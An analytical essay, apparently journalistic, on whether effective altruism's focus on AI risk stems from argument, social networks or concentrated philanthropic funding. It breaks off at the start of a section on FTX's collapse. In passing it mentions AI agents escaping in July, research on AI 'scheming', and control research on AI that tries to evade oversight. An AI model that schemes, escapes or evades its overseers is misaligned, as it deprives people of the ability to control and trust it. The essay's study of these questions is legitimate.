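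Those people were also close to Karnofsky. He shared a house with the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead, who by 2016 worked for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky himself raised the possibility that his social circle had influenced him, and judged it a relatively minor factor. He may be right, but people are bad at telling how much their friends have influenced them, and nobody can know what he would have concluded if he had lived with someone else.

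Karnofsky's shift from sceptic to advocate had large consequences for the field. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, called it "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's taking up the work. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of research grants run by the Future of Life Institute. The next year Karnofsky announced, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that it would commit more to this cause than to any other, chiefly in senior staff time. He noted that most of the few organisations devoted to reducing the risk had connections to EA, and that few of their people had much experience of mainstream AI research. He wanted leading AI researchers to take over much of the thinking.

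The group of people involved remained small as the grants grew. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), which explains the $30 million grant, discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the funder and lived in Karnofsky's house. Karnofsky, who was by then engaged to Daniela Amodei, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy had also already decided to fund the growth of EA itself, with Beckstead in charge. Karnofsky thought one of the best things a philanthropist could do was to support communities that deeply share the donor's values. Persuasion therefore explains the funder's belief much better than it explains the beliefs of people who joined later, because they encountered the argument in a community that the funder was paying to enlarge.

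### The organisers and Singer reply

When the Trump administration turned against EA in 2026, EA organisers replied that nobody was in a position to direct the movement. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP that having no leader was a good thing, even if it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told." Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit, said at a conference in New York that participants share values but interpret them differently. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the same event, had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause, but now thinks he was totally wrong. Karnofsky changed his mind in a similar way. But a reporter at an EA conference will mostly meet doubters who changed their minds, since those who still have doubts have less reason to attend.

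The organisers' other claim, that EA is not the same as AI safety, is easier to check. Singer writes that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's higher estimate of funding for work on existential risk from AI is a little over $1 billion, less than half as much. The two totals may not cover the same years, but they fit Zachary Robinson's statement that global health gets more. Singer also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with EA. In it, 61 percent favoured using the movement's resources to relieve the present suffering of people and animals, while 35 percent favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He adds that people inside and outside EA have since become much more concerned about AI.

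Singer may be the best counterexample to the White House memo, which called him the movement's philosophical touchstone. He says this exaggerates his importance and that he has never been an AI doomer. He has often criticised some effective altruists for paying what he considers too much attention to extinction. If the movement's leaders were dictating a doctrine, one would expect its supposed leading philosopher to hold it. Singer does now want AI controlled, because he thinks extremely serious harm short of extinction is no longer a distant prospect, and he mentions the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. However, he is a retired professor who made his name decades before EA existed, so he risks less by disagreeing than a young researcher on a one-year grant does.

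### Teaching people to reason, or finding people who already do

Some defenders go further and say that EA makes people more independent. Koehler (2025) works on the website of 80,000 Hours, which has made AI its focus. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, she argues that nobody yet has a reliable way to make advanced AI turn out well, so the field needs people who can think for themselves and change course. She says EA's introductory material explains the reasons behind its priorities, notes the uncertainties, and teaches general ideas that readers can apply to new questions, such as caring more about a problem when it affects more people. As evidence she points to how varied EA's projects are. People in the movement have earned money in order to give it away, saved donations for later generations to spend, and taken up the welfare of insects and other invertebrates,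 a combination that a central authority seems unlikely to have chosen.

Koehler published objections from readers of her memo. One reader thought that teaching the concepts achieves little, since they work only on someone who is already a "proto-EA". On that view, the material mainly filters for people who like this way of thinking and brings them together. Koehler replied that it often strengthens or spreads the ideas as well. The variety of people's projects can't settle this, because a filter that admits independent-minded people would also lead to varied projects. Settling it would require comparing how people reason before and after they join.

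There is also less variety within AI safety. A commenter called calebp listed 13 prominent people with at least a loose link to EA and noted that many of them work on somewhat conflicting agendas. They disagree about what to do, but all of them work on the problem. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, said that even the methods were not open to revision. She called EA's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic" and said young members feared they would not seem elite and sophisticated if they agreed with a more public campaign. Ben West replied that effective altruists made up more than 80 percent of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on, but less than a quarter of most of the AI companies' trust and safety teams. Elmore stood by her main point, that jobs at the leading companies attract most of the people EA trains.

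### Hearing only one side

People can weigh every argument they hear correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if they hear a lopsided selection. Suppose there are ten good reasons to think that AI threatens humanity and ten equally good reasons to think it doesn't. Each reason for the threat doubles the odds, and each reason against it halves them. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all twenty will end at even odds. Someone who starts at even odds but hears only nine for and three against will end at 64 to 1, or about 98 percent, and will truthfully say that the arguments persuaded her.

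A selection effect can produce this without anyone suppressing anything, because the people who find the danger convincing are the ones who stay to write the introductions, run the courses and answer questions at conferences. MacAskill worries that if early thinkers' views become the default and people who don't share them "bounce off", the movement will be less able to notice if its founders were mistaken. In 2012 Karnofsky accused the Singularity Institute of listening too selectively, but four years later he was looking for useful critics mainly among people who shared his values.

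The defenders' best answer is that they sought out opposing arguments. Karnofsky spent years making them himself, asked AI researchers for better ones, and was surprised by how little they had. The Economist's leader in Hindustan Times, which calls the movement admirable but dangerous, gives the defenders some outside support. It says that members will enthusiastically debate any topic, however controversial, credits them with repeated success in predicting how fast AI would progress, and observes that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that appeared on EA blogs years ago. The forecasts are the better evidence, because their accuracy doesn't depend on what the forecaster's friends think. But they are evidence about the speed of progress and the behaviour of today's systems, and much less about whether AI will kill everyone.

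The answer is fairly convincing in Karnofsky's case. He held the opposing view for years, and many of the people he argued with would have liked funding from him. A student who first hears the idea from a career advice organization already focused on AI is in a different position. She may think just as hard about the same arguments, but she would have to find the opposing ones herself.

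## The case that influence is concentrated though nobody gives orders

If that student finds the opposing arguments and they convince her, she still has to decide whether to say so. Her next job may depend on a reference from someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, her housemates may work for organisations trying to prevent that, and only one or two funders may be able to pay for her research. She could therefore have reasons to keep quiet even if nobody tells her to. People who hold the third view of the community think that hiring, friendship, shared reading and the fear of losing grants explain much of its agreement.

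None of these pressures has to be strong. Suppose that half of all newcomers worry about AI and half don't, and that they pass through a student group, a fellowship, a first job and a grant application. If each stage keeps 60 percent of the worried and 40 percent of the unworried, about 84 percent of those who remain at the end will be worried, even though someone looking at any single stage would see only a mild preference.

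The fullest version of this view from insiders is *Doing EA Better*, which about ten anonymous members posted on the EA Forum in January 2023. They had reached most of their criticisms separately, some as early as 2017, and had written most of its 20,000 words before FTX collapsed. Most worked on existential risk, and most were living on short grants or using up savings while applying for one. They applaud nearly all the causes that Open Philanthropy funds, and several work on AI risk themselves. So unlike many outside accusers, they don't want to discredit the cause, though people who struggle to get grants have a motive to complain about grantmakers.

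### Hiring for agreement

According to the anonymous group, when people in EA call a job candidate "value-aligned", they usually mean that she accepts a package of views that includes longtermism, some form of utilitarianism, the habit of attaching a probability to every belief, and an approach to existential risk that treats each danger separately and prefers technical fixes. Someone could want to do the most good possible and reject nearly all of this. The group says that EA employers and funders often choose value-aligned beginners over outside experts. It also knows of a young member with a background in disaster risk reduction whom other EAs repeatedly told to leave that field for AI alignment.

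John Halstead, an EA researcher who has written about climate change, replied under the post. He didn't deny that organisations hire for shared views, but said that in organisations where he had worked, mixing EAs with other people made everything harder. He argued that colleagues who disagree about whether stopping AI progress would be good will struggle to achieve much together. He also observed that people who praise diversity seldom ask for more Trump supporters or religious fundamentalists. The group conceded that it had gone too far in recommending diversity along "essentially all dimensions", but maintained that EA errs badly in the other direction.

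Halstead is probably right about how organisations get things done. But if an organisation hires people because they agree, an outsider can learn almost nothing from their agreement about whether they are correct. That is tolerable for a campaign group, but a bigger problem for a research institute whose staff appear in the press as experts who have looked into the question.

Convenience has a similar effect. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his new team. He said it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger from scratch. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. When a programme turns almost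 everyone away, even a slight preference for familiar people and opinions can decide who gets in.

### Friends, housemates and grantmakers

The community's senior people are often current or former friends, flatmates or partners, and they move between organisations that fund one another. *Doing EA Better* gives the example of Luke Muehlhauser, who left MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2015. Less than two years later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, and its donations eventually passed $14 million. Helen Toner worked for GiveWell, then Open Philanthropy, then GovAI, and then the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Open Philanthropy funded GovAI and gave CSET close to $100 million. *Doing EA Better* does not accuse Muehlhauser or Toner of malpractice.

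The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA grantmaker, is a more awkward example. In August 2019 the fund's own disclosures showed that several grants had gone to housemates and personal friends of the people who awarded them. The fund later said it would tighten its rules, but it then seems to have stopped publishing its conflicts of interest, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had tightened them.

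Transformer describes the same pattern some years later. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, by then headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The article's sources said people generally handle such conflicts in good faith. Even so, funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings tend to hear the same ideas at about the same time.

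These friendships probably affect which research looks promising more than whether AI looks dangerous. Many young researchers have recently taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, one of the field's best-known organisations, calls this surge of interest "misguided" and attributes it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. If he is right, a few people with money and prestige made this research fashionable without instructing anyone to do it. But Hendrycks criticised it publicly, and Google DeepMind announced in the week the article appeared that it was pulling back from some of its work in the area, so established people can evidently resist this kind of influence. Trainees who need a mentor have less choice, because they have to work on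 what the mentors work on.

### What members read and who can answer back

EA reading lists draw heavily on a few authors, chiefly MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom, and the anonymous group says this gives newcomers a false impression of how settled the questions are. Its members know people with a strong interest in existential risk who had never heard of much of the academic work on it. The group also complains that EAs cite Stuart Russell as an authority on the dangers of AI, but ignore or attack climate scientists of similar standing who warn that climate change is an existential threat. Halstead replied that his relaxed view of climate change matches that of climate economists and doesn't contradict the UN's climate panel. If so, both sides are choosing among experts and disagree about which ones to trust.

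The discussion sites also favour people who are already well established. On the EA Forum, a user's votes gain weight as other users upvote her posts, and some users' votes count ten or even sixteen times as much as a newcomer's. A comment with a score of minus five may therefore have had thirteen supporters and only a couple of opponents whose votes carried more weight. The site hides comments that fall below a certain score. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how moderators on LessWrong read every newcomer's first contribution before letting it through. Votes on LessWrong also have different weights. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment for a living isn't enough to qualify.

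The sites have such rules because they keep out a lot of low-quality writing. The rules could also keep out unorthodox views, but some evidence suggests that EA Forum voters like some criticism. The highest-scoring later post there that links to *Doing EA Better* is "University EA Groups Need Fixing", with 381 points.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how these places fit together and how the community develops and maintains itself. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and a way of producing knowledge, and that its recruiting and research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary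 computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job at an AI company. She eventually realises that the community that influenced her major decisions is also shaping how politicians and journalists think about AI.

This account is plausible and doesn't require anyone to be directing the community. But it also fits many fields that nobody considers suspect, because any young discipline needs recruits, meetings and somewhere to publish. To show that something has gone wrong in AI safety, critics would have to find mistakes that outsiders would have caught. The special issue that carried the paper makes a similar complaint about mainstream computer science. According to a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what people can say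 in that field's publications. If both complaints are correct, a researcher who leaves the safety community for mainstream computer science will still be in a field shaped by a few wealthy people.

Research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, may contain a mistake of this sort. A paper cited by Transformer warns that people who study scheming may be repeating the errors of scientists who thought, some fifty years ago, that they had taught apes language. Those scientists wanted to find language and read too much into what the apes did. Most papers that report scheming come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected dangerous AI, so these researchers may be prone to the same error. The paper treats the danger as serious and calls for stricter experiments for that reason.

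The community has partly given up on outside reviewers, who might judge its work more strictly. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and they were busy and nobody wanted to. Their impatience is partly reasonable, because even the fastest conferences take about three months, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety nonprofit, says that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

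### What EA tells the public and what it tells itself

Newcomers might also be led from one belief to another without noticing. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that EA has always run two projects under one name. The public and new recruits hear about poverty and effective charities, while the core cares about AI and existential risk. Phrases such as "doing good" cover both, so the trust people gain in the first project carries over to the second. She calls this a funnel. Weiss-Blatt similarly complains of a bait-and-switch, but Gleiberman has much more evidence.

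She spent four years reading what EAs write online, without joining in. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum and 242 from LessWrong, and she used web archives to recover pages that organisations had deleted. She interviewed nobody, because she thought the Centre for Effective Altruism had so much control over what outsiders hear that members would be franker among themselves. Her method is a sensible way to study what leaders wanted newcomers to think, but it is a poor guide to newcomers' actual views, particularly as she gave priority to posts by leaders and posts about outreach.

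Gleiberman's documents establish that EA's interest in AI goes back to the start, as the 2014 survey also suggests. It is less clear whether anyone hid it. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that new members tended to start with poverty or animals, then heard the arguments about existential risk and "often are convinced". Gleiberman quotes this as evidence that the agenda was there all along. The passage does describe a funnel, but it also describes people changing their minds after hearing an argument, and MacAskill wrote it where anyone could read it. Movement leaders have since complained repeatedly in public that outsiders think EA is only about charity for the poor. The ambiguity may also have arisen without anyone planning it, because "do the most good" can lead to mosquito nets or to AI safety, depending on whether one assumes that anyone can predictably influence the far future.

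Sebo (2024), writing in the Georgetown Journal of Law & Public Policy, offers the milder hypothesis that effective altruism is "partly esoteric". Philosophers call a moral view esoteric if it may do better when its followers don't always teach or apply it openly. Sebo thinks that someone who wants to do the most good has to think indirectly, using that aim to choose more immediate ones. He adds that how far EA is esoteric is an empirical question he can't fully answer.

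Gleiberman did find one thing close to instruction. EA groups have published numerous guides on how to talk about the movement to different audiences, and the Centre for Effective Altruism advises members to consult it before they give interviews. *Doing EA Better* complains that local organisers are told never to speak to the press and to send journalists to the Centre. This guidance crosses organisational boundaries, so it comes nearer to central direction than anything the outside accusers have produced. But it concerns how members present EA to strangers and doesn't require them to hold any particular view about the risk from AI.

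### Fear of losing a grant

The anonymous group distinguishes "shallow" criticism from "deep" criticism. It says that EAs welcome shallow criticism, such as a proposal to rate some charity 12 percent higher. Deep critics attack the package of orthodox views, the prominent people who hold it, or the way donors made their money. The group says that these critics get a reputation for "poor epistemics", EA's phrase for bad thinking, and that some have learned to pose their objections as naive questions.

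The group thinks people stay silent mainly because of funding. Funders have said that they value pluralism, and the group believes them. But its members see few dissenters among the people who get grants. They have also seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the scientists weren't value-aligned, and they wonder what those grantmakers say in private. Since the grantmakers know each other, an applicant who offends one may expect the others to hear about it.

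Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp are the best-known case. Kemp worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2021 they wrote the paper "Democratising Risk" because they thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense", as Cremer (2023) recalls in *How effective altruists ignored risk*. They criticised what they call the techno-utopian approach, in which researchers list separate dangers, estimate how likely each is to cause an existential catastrophe, and work on them one at a time. They also argued that people elsewhere might not share Silicon Valley's idea of a good future, and that how much risk to accept is partly a political question.

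By their own account, Cremer and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. They and their colleagues disagreed about whether to publish it, whether potential EA funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the people they criticised would be upset. According to *Doing EA Better*, several senior figures tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders, and the conflict at the Cambridge centre lasted for much of 2021. Cremer and Kemp revised the paper 27 times to make it sound conciliatory. Some readers still called it "combative" or "uncharitable", and some accused them of making a show of courage.

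After publication, leaders of the movement said that such criticism was valuable, but the group objects that the leaders then hardly discussed its content. Halstead calls the case controversial, points out that Cremer and Kemp signed their names, and asks which other critics have suffered serious consequences. In the accounts given by Cremer, Kemp and the group, no funder threatens anybody, and the pressure comes from colleagues guessing how funders would react. The story is therefore weak evidence of central direction but good evidence of concentrated influence, because a funder that people are afraid to offend can affect what they publish without knowing that the paper exists.

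The clearest case of superiors deciding what researchers may publish comes from an AI company, OpenAI. A former employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. At OpenAI, at least, formal control seems to have made it harder to raise alarm publicly.

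### The contest for criticism

In 2022 EA held a contest for criticism of itself. It drew 341 entries, and 31 of them won a share of $120,000. Few political movements or churches pay their critics, so the contest is evidence that EA tolerates dissent. Halstead says the community also rewarded him after he and a co-author argued that most of the money EA had spent had gone to highly suboptimal causes.

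The anonymous group isn't impressed, and points to a losing essay about conflicts of interest by someone using the name Sven Rone. The essay warned against depending on very rich donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, quotes its warning that attacks on Bankman-Fried, FTX or cryptocurrency could tarnish EA's reputation. FTX collapsed two months later. The group says Rone used a pseudonym for fear of career repercussions. Someone else posted a comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, then deleted it after other users voted it down heavily.

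In hindsight, the judges didn't give a prize to the most useful entry. But about 91 percent of entries won nothing, so one good essay among the losers doesn't show that the judges were biased against deep criticism. One could test for bias by having readers who don't know the results sort all 341 entries into shallow and deep, then comparing how often each kind won. The group also thinks contests suit small, specific objections, and it wants heterodox people on the judging panels.

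Halstead's experience doesn't settle much either. The group answered that he was a well-known researcher at a core EA organisation with mostly orthodox views, so his criticism was bound to be more acceptable. It admitted that its original definition of deep criticism had neglected the critic's seniority. This is fair, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because anyone who criticises EA and prospers can be discounted as too senior.

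### How to look for silence

Halstead asked for other examples and was told that a chilling effect stops people from publishing, so "of course there are few examples to point to". That is true, but there would also be few examples if hardly anybody was afraid. Telling these two cases apart requires looking for things that only frightened people do.

The group stayed anonymous, and it says that several people commented on its post that they had kept quiet about particular issues to protect their access to EA's money and events. By February 2023 somebody had written a Forum post titled "The number of burner accounts is too damn high", referring to accounts that people create to avoid using their names. This suggests that quite a few members were afraid to speak openly, though it doesn't show whether they had reason to be.

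Researchers may never find out whether their funders would punish criticism. Suppose a researcher thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that a critical essay will cost her next year's grant of $80,000. Her expected loss is $4,000, and nobody is paying her for the essay, so she doesn't write it. If everyone in her position does the same, no funder gets the chance to show that it would have renewed the grant, and researchers keep believing the 5 percent estimate whether or not it is right. A funder's promise to tolerate criticism won't easily change their minds.

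Transformer's article is a small test of this. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is the magazine's primary funder. Transformer still published a long complaint that a tight circle of EA donors pays for much of the field, that these ties may lead people to mistake groupthink for truth, and that ideas aren't getting the scrutiny they deserve. Coefficient Giving evidently didn't prevent its publication, and the editors weren't too afraid to print it. But the article never suggests that the risk from AI is small, and a funder would find it hard to punish a magazine without its readers noticing.

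An anonymous survey would help more, provided respondents trusted the anonymity and someone compared their answers with what people in similar jobs say under their own names. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts to answer from their own view of the world and, as far as possible, not to defer to others. That may reduce deference, but it won't reassure someone who is worried about her funding. An anonymous survey could also check the claim in *Doing EA Better* that a large proportion of researchers on catastrophic risk, plausibly a sizeable majority, reject EA's priorities, its methods, or the whole idea of dividing the subject into separate risks. Even if that is right, the hidden disagreement would mostly be about how much emphasis AI deserves and how to study it, and it wouldn't follow that many of these researchers secretly think AI is safe.

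### The leaders' meeting and the case for more coordination

The private meeting of senior people that MacAskill described is the obvious place to look for central direction. Attendance is by invitation, and *Doing EA Better* asks the organisers to explain how they choose the participants. Their agreements aren't binding, since no participant has authority over another's organisation, but many of them run organisations or decide on grants. If five directors leave convinced that the field needs more policy staff, five organisations will start hiring, and to a job applicant this will look much like the result of an order. Minutes of the meeting would help to distinguish persuasion from orders, as would a comparison of the directors' plans before and after it.

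One episode suggests the leaders coordinate less than outsiders suppose. In 2022 MacAskill tried to broker a deal in which Bankman-Fried would have joined Elon Musk in buying Twitter. The deal could have used up much of the fortune Bankman-Fried had promised to EA. A centrally run movement would presumably have discussed it first, but the anonymous group says the two men seem to have decided on it by themselves.

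For this reason some of EA's critics want more formal coordination. The group wants members to elect leaders and be able to recall them, hold referendums on the largest decisions, and make funding decisions collectively within five years, starting with small sums in a safe area. It would break up the big funders within three years and have EA organisations halve their dependence on EA money and technology billionaires within five. It also wants a separate foundation to pay for investigations of EA, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a lottery for some grants once reviewers have removed the hopeless applications. Many of these ideas come from Cremer. The group says that EA's leaders have rejected even small experiments of this kind with little explanation. The Forum post *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* supports many of her reforms. It acknowledges that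 they would slow organisations down, but argues that FTX has made the delay easier to justify.

Halstead thinks that voting on grants would be a disaster, because the roughly $10 billion Open Philanthropy had to give away would attract people who had never cared about EA to vote. He expects spending on AI, engineered pandemics and farm animals would fall close to zero. The group answered that it had never proposed giving a vote to everyone who asked, and that deciding who should have one is a problem to solve rather than a reason to give up. Neither side addresses a more basic difficulty. The money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, who could take the rest of their fortune elsewhere if they disliked the results of a vote.

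Yet Halstead also wants stronger safeguards against rich donors. He complains that FTX suddenly went into politics, against the movement's earlier judgement, and that too few people questioned it. He wants "far better systems" to stop donors from determining what gets done, but such systems would probably need someone with the authority to refuse a donor. The anonymous group's plan would reduce the power of a handful of funders, but it would also create EA's first body whose decisions the losing side was supposed to accept.

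## Does the money produce the belief?

Any body with the power to refuse donors would spend most of its time on one donor, Coefficient Giving. The funder's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

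These totals would be the same whether the money created the concern about AI risk or went to people who already had it. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what people believed before the money came, and what happened where it stopped or never came.

### Who pays

The fullest list of donors is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people who are looking for grants. Its figures are often best guesses from public information. The main ones, in millions of dollars, are:

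| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
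| Manifund | Donors using an open platform | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |

The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving is $400 million, higher than the funder's own figure of $351 million. Coefficient's total may leave out policy grants, since its description of the total doesn't mention them.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share of the total and adding up the squares. A single funder would score 1, and ten equal funders would score 0.1. Adding roughly $13 million for two small funds brings the bulletin's 2025 total to $554 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent. Its squared share is 0.52 and the other funders' squares add 0.02, so the index is about 0.54. With Coefficient's own figure, it is 0.51. Either way, the money is about as concentrated as if two equal funders supplied all of it. American competition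 authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18.

The list leaves out the Future of Life Institute (FLI), companies' own spending and governments. According to *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, FLI gave other charities $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024, and spent a further $8.6 million on its other programmes in 2024. Adding its 2024 spending to the list would lower the index from 0.51 to about 0.48. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate included $665 million for FLI, but FLI's grants over the two years came to about 2.5 percent of that sum, so most of it was not reaching researchers or campaigners in those years.

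Company and government money is harder to count. AI companies pay their own safety researchers, and several governments run AI safety institutes. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a research nonprofit whose supporters in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the think tank CSET, and a fund backed by the AI companies' industry body. Even with this many donors, the money can come largely from one fortune. CSET had itself received large grants from Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended only $0.9 million for FAR.AI that year.

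Coefficient's dominance also depends on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy against climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, and Coefficient's $168 million would be 22 to 37 percent of that. The paper still describes Coefficient's share as "concentrated". The safest conclusion is that Coefficient dominates grants aimed at catastrophic risk, but has a much smaller share of everything people call AI safety.

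If the bulletin's forecasts for 2026 are right, the index will fall to about 0.38 even though Coefficient is giving far more, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing faster. The Longview forecast may be wrong, since it just doubles the figure for the first six months. The index also doesn't measure how many people advise the donors. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years, but most of that money depends on a "tiny number" of advisers. If the new donors all ask the same few people where to give, decisions will stay about as concentrated as before, even with more sources of money.

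Those few people now decide quickly. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with him.

### How a grant can change what people say

The simplest way for a funder to influence opinion is to choose whom to pay, and plenty of documents support this. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than through applications. Its staff see helping to create organisations they think should exist as part of their job, and they recently approved $160 million for a new one, Resolution, their largest AI safety grant. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff count $330 million in grants from Open Philanthropy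 by 2023 and write that this money allowed it to express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. Siméon Campos works in the field himself, as the founder of SaferAI, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 in 2025.

A funder could also attach conditions, but the ones on record concern money, not what recipients conclude about AI. In Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted such a pledge got a boost in the evaluation. This pushes recipients towards other donors, roughly the opposite of what a controlling funder would want.

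Applicants may also guess what a funder likes and adjust to it. With Tallinn they hardly need to guess, because he publishes his priorities, which include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Open Philanthropy was much less definite in its early years. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, Luke Muehlhauser explained that he and his colleagues there didn't know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, or whether speeding up AI development would be good or bad. An applicant could not have won them over by supporting regulation, because they had no position on it.

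Muehlhauser also wrote that they would fund useful work whether or not the grantee had any interest in "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. The 37 grants he listed included one to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and one for the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued for years against Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden AI takeover. This is good evidence that applicants didn't have to share the funder's worry in 2020. The evidence on whether they felt they had to is mostly the testimony of people like the anonymous critics in *Doing EA Better*.

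Finally, organisations that suit a funder survive and others close. Asked whether safety groups such as Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said this infrastructure "clearly would not exist" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Redwood, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Dependence on this scale is well documented, but to find out whether it favours one set of beliefs, we would need to know what the rejected applicants believed and how many of their projects ended.

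### Who held the view before the large grants

The history of the field's first organisation is evidence against the idea that money produced the belief, because the believers did not appear after the money. According to Campos and Schiff, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people. In 2005 its staff turned against that purpose and began working on the dangers instead, because they had realised that a superintelligence might do great harm, or even cause extinction.

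MIRI had donors, but its budget was tiny. The theft that Karnofsky complained about implies that it was below $600,000 in 2009. MIRI's leading donor was Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, the first company that openly set out to build such AI, and Thiel became its first investor. He was evidently willing to fund both warnings about AI and its development, so he is an unlikely source of MIRI's fears.

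Large donations began in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to FLI and Open Philanthropy started funding the field. By then MIRI and Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford had written most of the influential early work, and researchers still use terms they made popular, such as "alignment". That timing is strong evidence against the claim that donors invented the concern, but it doesn't show whether money influenced the people who joined later.

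The money does seem to have affected which version of the belief prevailed. Campos and Schiff describe a shift of power after 2015, away from MIRI and towards people around Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. The newcomers were less pessimistic because they thought the technical problems were more tractable and expected AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to learn from each system before building the next. They also wanted to work closely with AI companies, and Open Philanthropy's grants strengthened that approach. If so, Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, made the field less frightened than it might otherwise have been, which would count against the accusation that it manufactured fear.

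### When FTX's money vanished

FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 looks like an ideal experiment because a major donor disappeared within days, for reasons unrelated to AI. If the belief depended on that donor's money, the people who lost their grants should have moved to other subjects or begun to sound less worried.

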